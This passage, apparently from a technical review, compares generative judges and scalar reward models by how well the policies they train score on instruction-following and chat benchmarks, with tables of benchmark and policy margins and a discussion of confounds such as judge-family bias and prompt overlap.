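| Tulu 3 8B SFT (starting policy) | 72.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| Trained with VerIF | 83.7 | 27.6 | 22.8 | 44.7 |
| Trained with Skill-RM | 84.8 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 45.9 |

VerIF is an existing method that checks instructions with a mixture of rules and language models. Skill-RM beats it by 1.1 points on IFEval, or about six prompts, and by nothing on IFBench. Programs score both tests, which makes them harder to game than Arena-Hard. Most of Skill-RM's lead comes from AdvancedIF, which was scored by a larger model from the same Qwen3.5 family as the judge. If the two models share preferences, that would favour Skill-RM's policy.

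In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference written by the starting policy, and the policy earned a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training with the plain Qwen3.5-27B judge raised the policy's average score from 37.0 to 40.7. The average reached 43.1 with the Python tool and 44.8 with the checklist version of the procedure.

On three reward-model benchmarks, though, the Python tool had lowered the same judge's average from 83.9 to 83.6. A program that counts words or checks formatting evidently helps more in training a policy to obey instructions than in judging the mixed questions of a general benchmark. Chen and colleagues also found that the judge did better on benchmarks when it could open extra material as needed than when the material was pasted into its prompt. This advantage disappeared in policy training, where instruction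 checks in the prompt gave averages of 45.6 and 44.8, while the same checks as separate resources gave 44.4 and 44.6.

Chen and colleagues did not train a policy with a scalar model, but they compared one with Skill-RM in best-of-10 sampling. Skill-RM and the scalar model, the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, each chose among ten answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Skill-RM chose better answers on IFEval and on HumanEval+, a coding test. The scalar model is less than a third of Skill-RM's size and needs only one pass per answer.

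*Skill-RM* also reports how well various models rank several answers by how closely they follow instructions, which is close to what GRPO requires. It measures this with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the correct order. A 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scores 0.05, and the Llama-3.1-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model trained on 26 million pairs, scores 0.13. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer general model used as a judge without any judge training, scores 0.41, and Skill-RM scores 0.52. Reinforcement learning on verdicts gave RM-R1 almost no ability to rank these answers, although it averages more than 80 on the benchmarks in its own paper.

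Training with the judge took a lot of compute. In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used 8 GPUs to train the policy and another 16 to run the judge.

### Policies trained with Skywork-Reward-V2

Zhilin Wang criticised the first version of the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper for reporting no policy training. In an appendix to the later version, Liu and colleagues use four of Skywork's scalar reward models to train two policies by reinforcement learning. They report averages over two versions of Arena-Hard and two similar tests, MT-Bench and WildBench, all of which use language models to score the answers.

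| Training | Reward-model benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| 2024 scalar model, Llama 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| 2024 scalar model, Gemma-2-27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.7 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Official chat model | | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The four scalar models rank in the same order on seven reward-model benchmarks as their policies do in both columns. Policies trained with the best scalar model also score slightly higher than the chat models that Meta and Alibaba released from the same base models. The Llama policy's lead comes mainly from WildBench, and Meta's chat model scores higher on the older version of Arena-Hard, 24.9 to 20.8.

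These results count in favour of scalar models. Reward models that produce no written reasoning can evidently train good policies, and better preference data improves both the policies and the benchmark scores.

The Llama-based V2 model trained the Qwen policy better than the Qwen-based one did, so the effect of model family that Malik and colleagues found doesn't dominate here. However, the Llama-based model is also twice as large.

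The choice of prompts probably helped the newer models. Liu and colleagues took the policy's training prompts from their own pool of preference data, which also supplied the V2 models' training pairs. Malik and colleagues found that reward models did worse when the policy's prompts differed from the ones the reward models were trained on. This may have hurt the 2024 models, so the V2 models' lead could be smaller on neutral prompts.

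The human evaluation in the same appendix is Skywork's private test of how often the reward models agree with people. It doesn't involve people rating the trained policies.

### Generative judges behind released models

Generative judges have already helped train publicly available models. Chen and colleagues cite Kimi K2, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot trained partly with a self-critique mechanism for subjective tasks.

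The 8-billion-parameter DPO version of Tulu 3, trained directly on about 270,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o, averages 60.3 on the nine tasks that Malik and colleagues used. Malik and colleagues also trained scalar models on the same pairs and used them as rewards for PPO. Six of those models, trained with normal labels, produced policies that average between 59.5 and 60.7.

Learning directly from the judge's verdicts therefore worked about as well as learning from a scalar model trained on them. The comparison isn't exact, because DPO and PPO differ in other ways and the PPO scores benefit from choosing the best checkpoint. GPT-4o was also a general model prompted to judge, not one trained to judge by reinforcement learning.

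### Policy margins beside benchmark margins

The final table shows each model's lead on reward-model benchmarks next to the lead of the policy it trained. The studies use different tests, so margins within a row can be compared only in direction and rough size. The CE-RM row shows the average of the three Arena-Hard scores for groups of eight, and the two Qwen3.5-27B rows come from the experiment with a fixed reference answer.

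| Comparison | Policy and method | Benchmark margin | Policy margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM 8B over Skywork's 2024 scalar model | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| STEP-GRM 4B over the same scalar model | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| STEP-GRM 8B over ArmoRM (scalar) | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| CE-RM 4B over CompassJudger-1 32B | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | +20.9 | +5.7 |
| Skill-RM over plain Qwen3.5-27B | Tulu 3 8B, GRPO | +2.3 | +4.1 |
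| Qwen3.5-27B with Python over without | Tulu 3 8B, GRPO | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B over 2024 Gemma 27B (both scalar) | Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | +14.5 | +6.5 |
| The same two scalar models | Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | +14.5 | +3.3 |
| Best Llama-based scalar model over the Tulu-based one with the best policy | Tulu 3 8B, PPO | +17.3 | −6.2 |

Only the first three rows compare a reasoning judge with a scalar model, and both scalar models date from 2024. None of these studies trained one policy with a reinforcement-learned judge and another with Skywork-Reward-V2.
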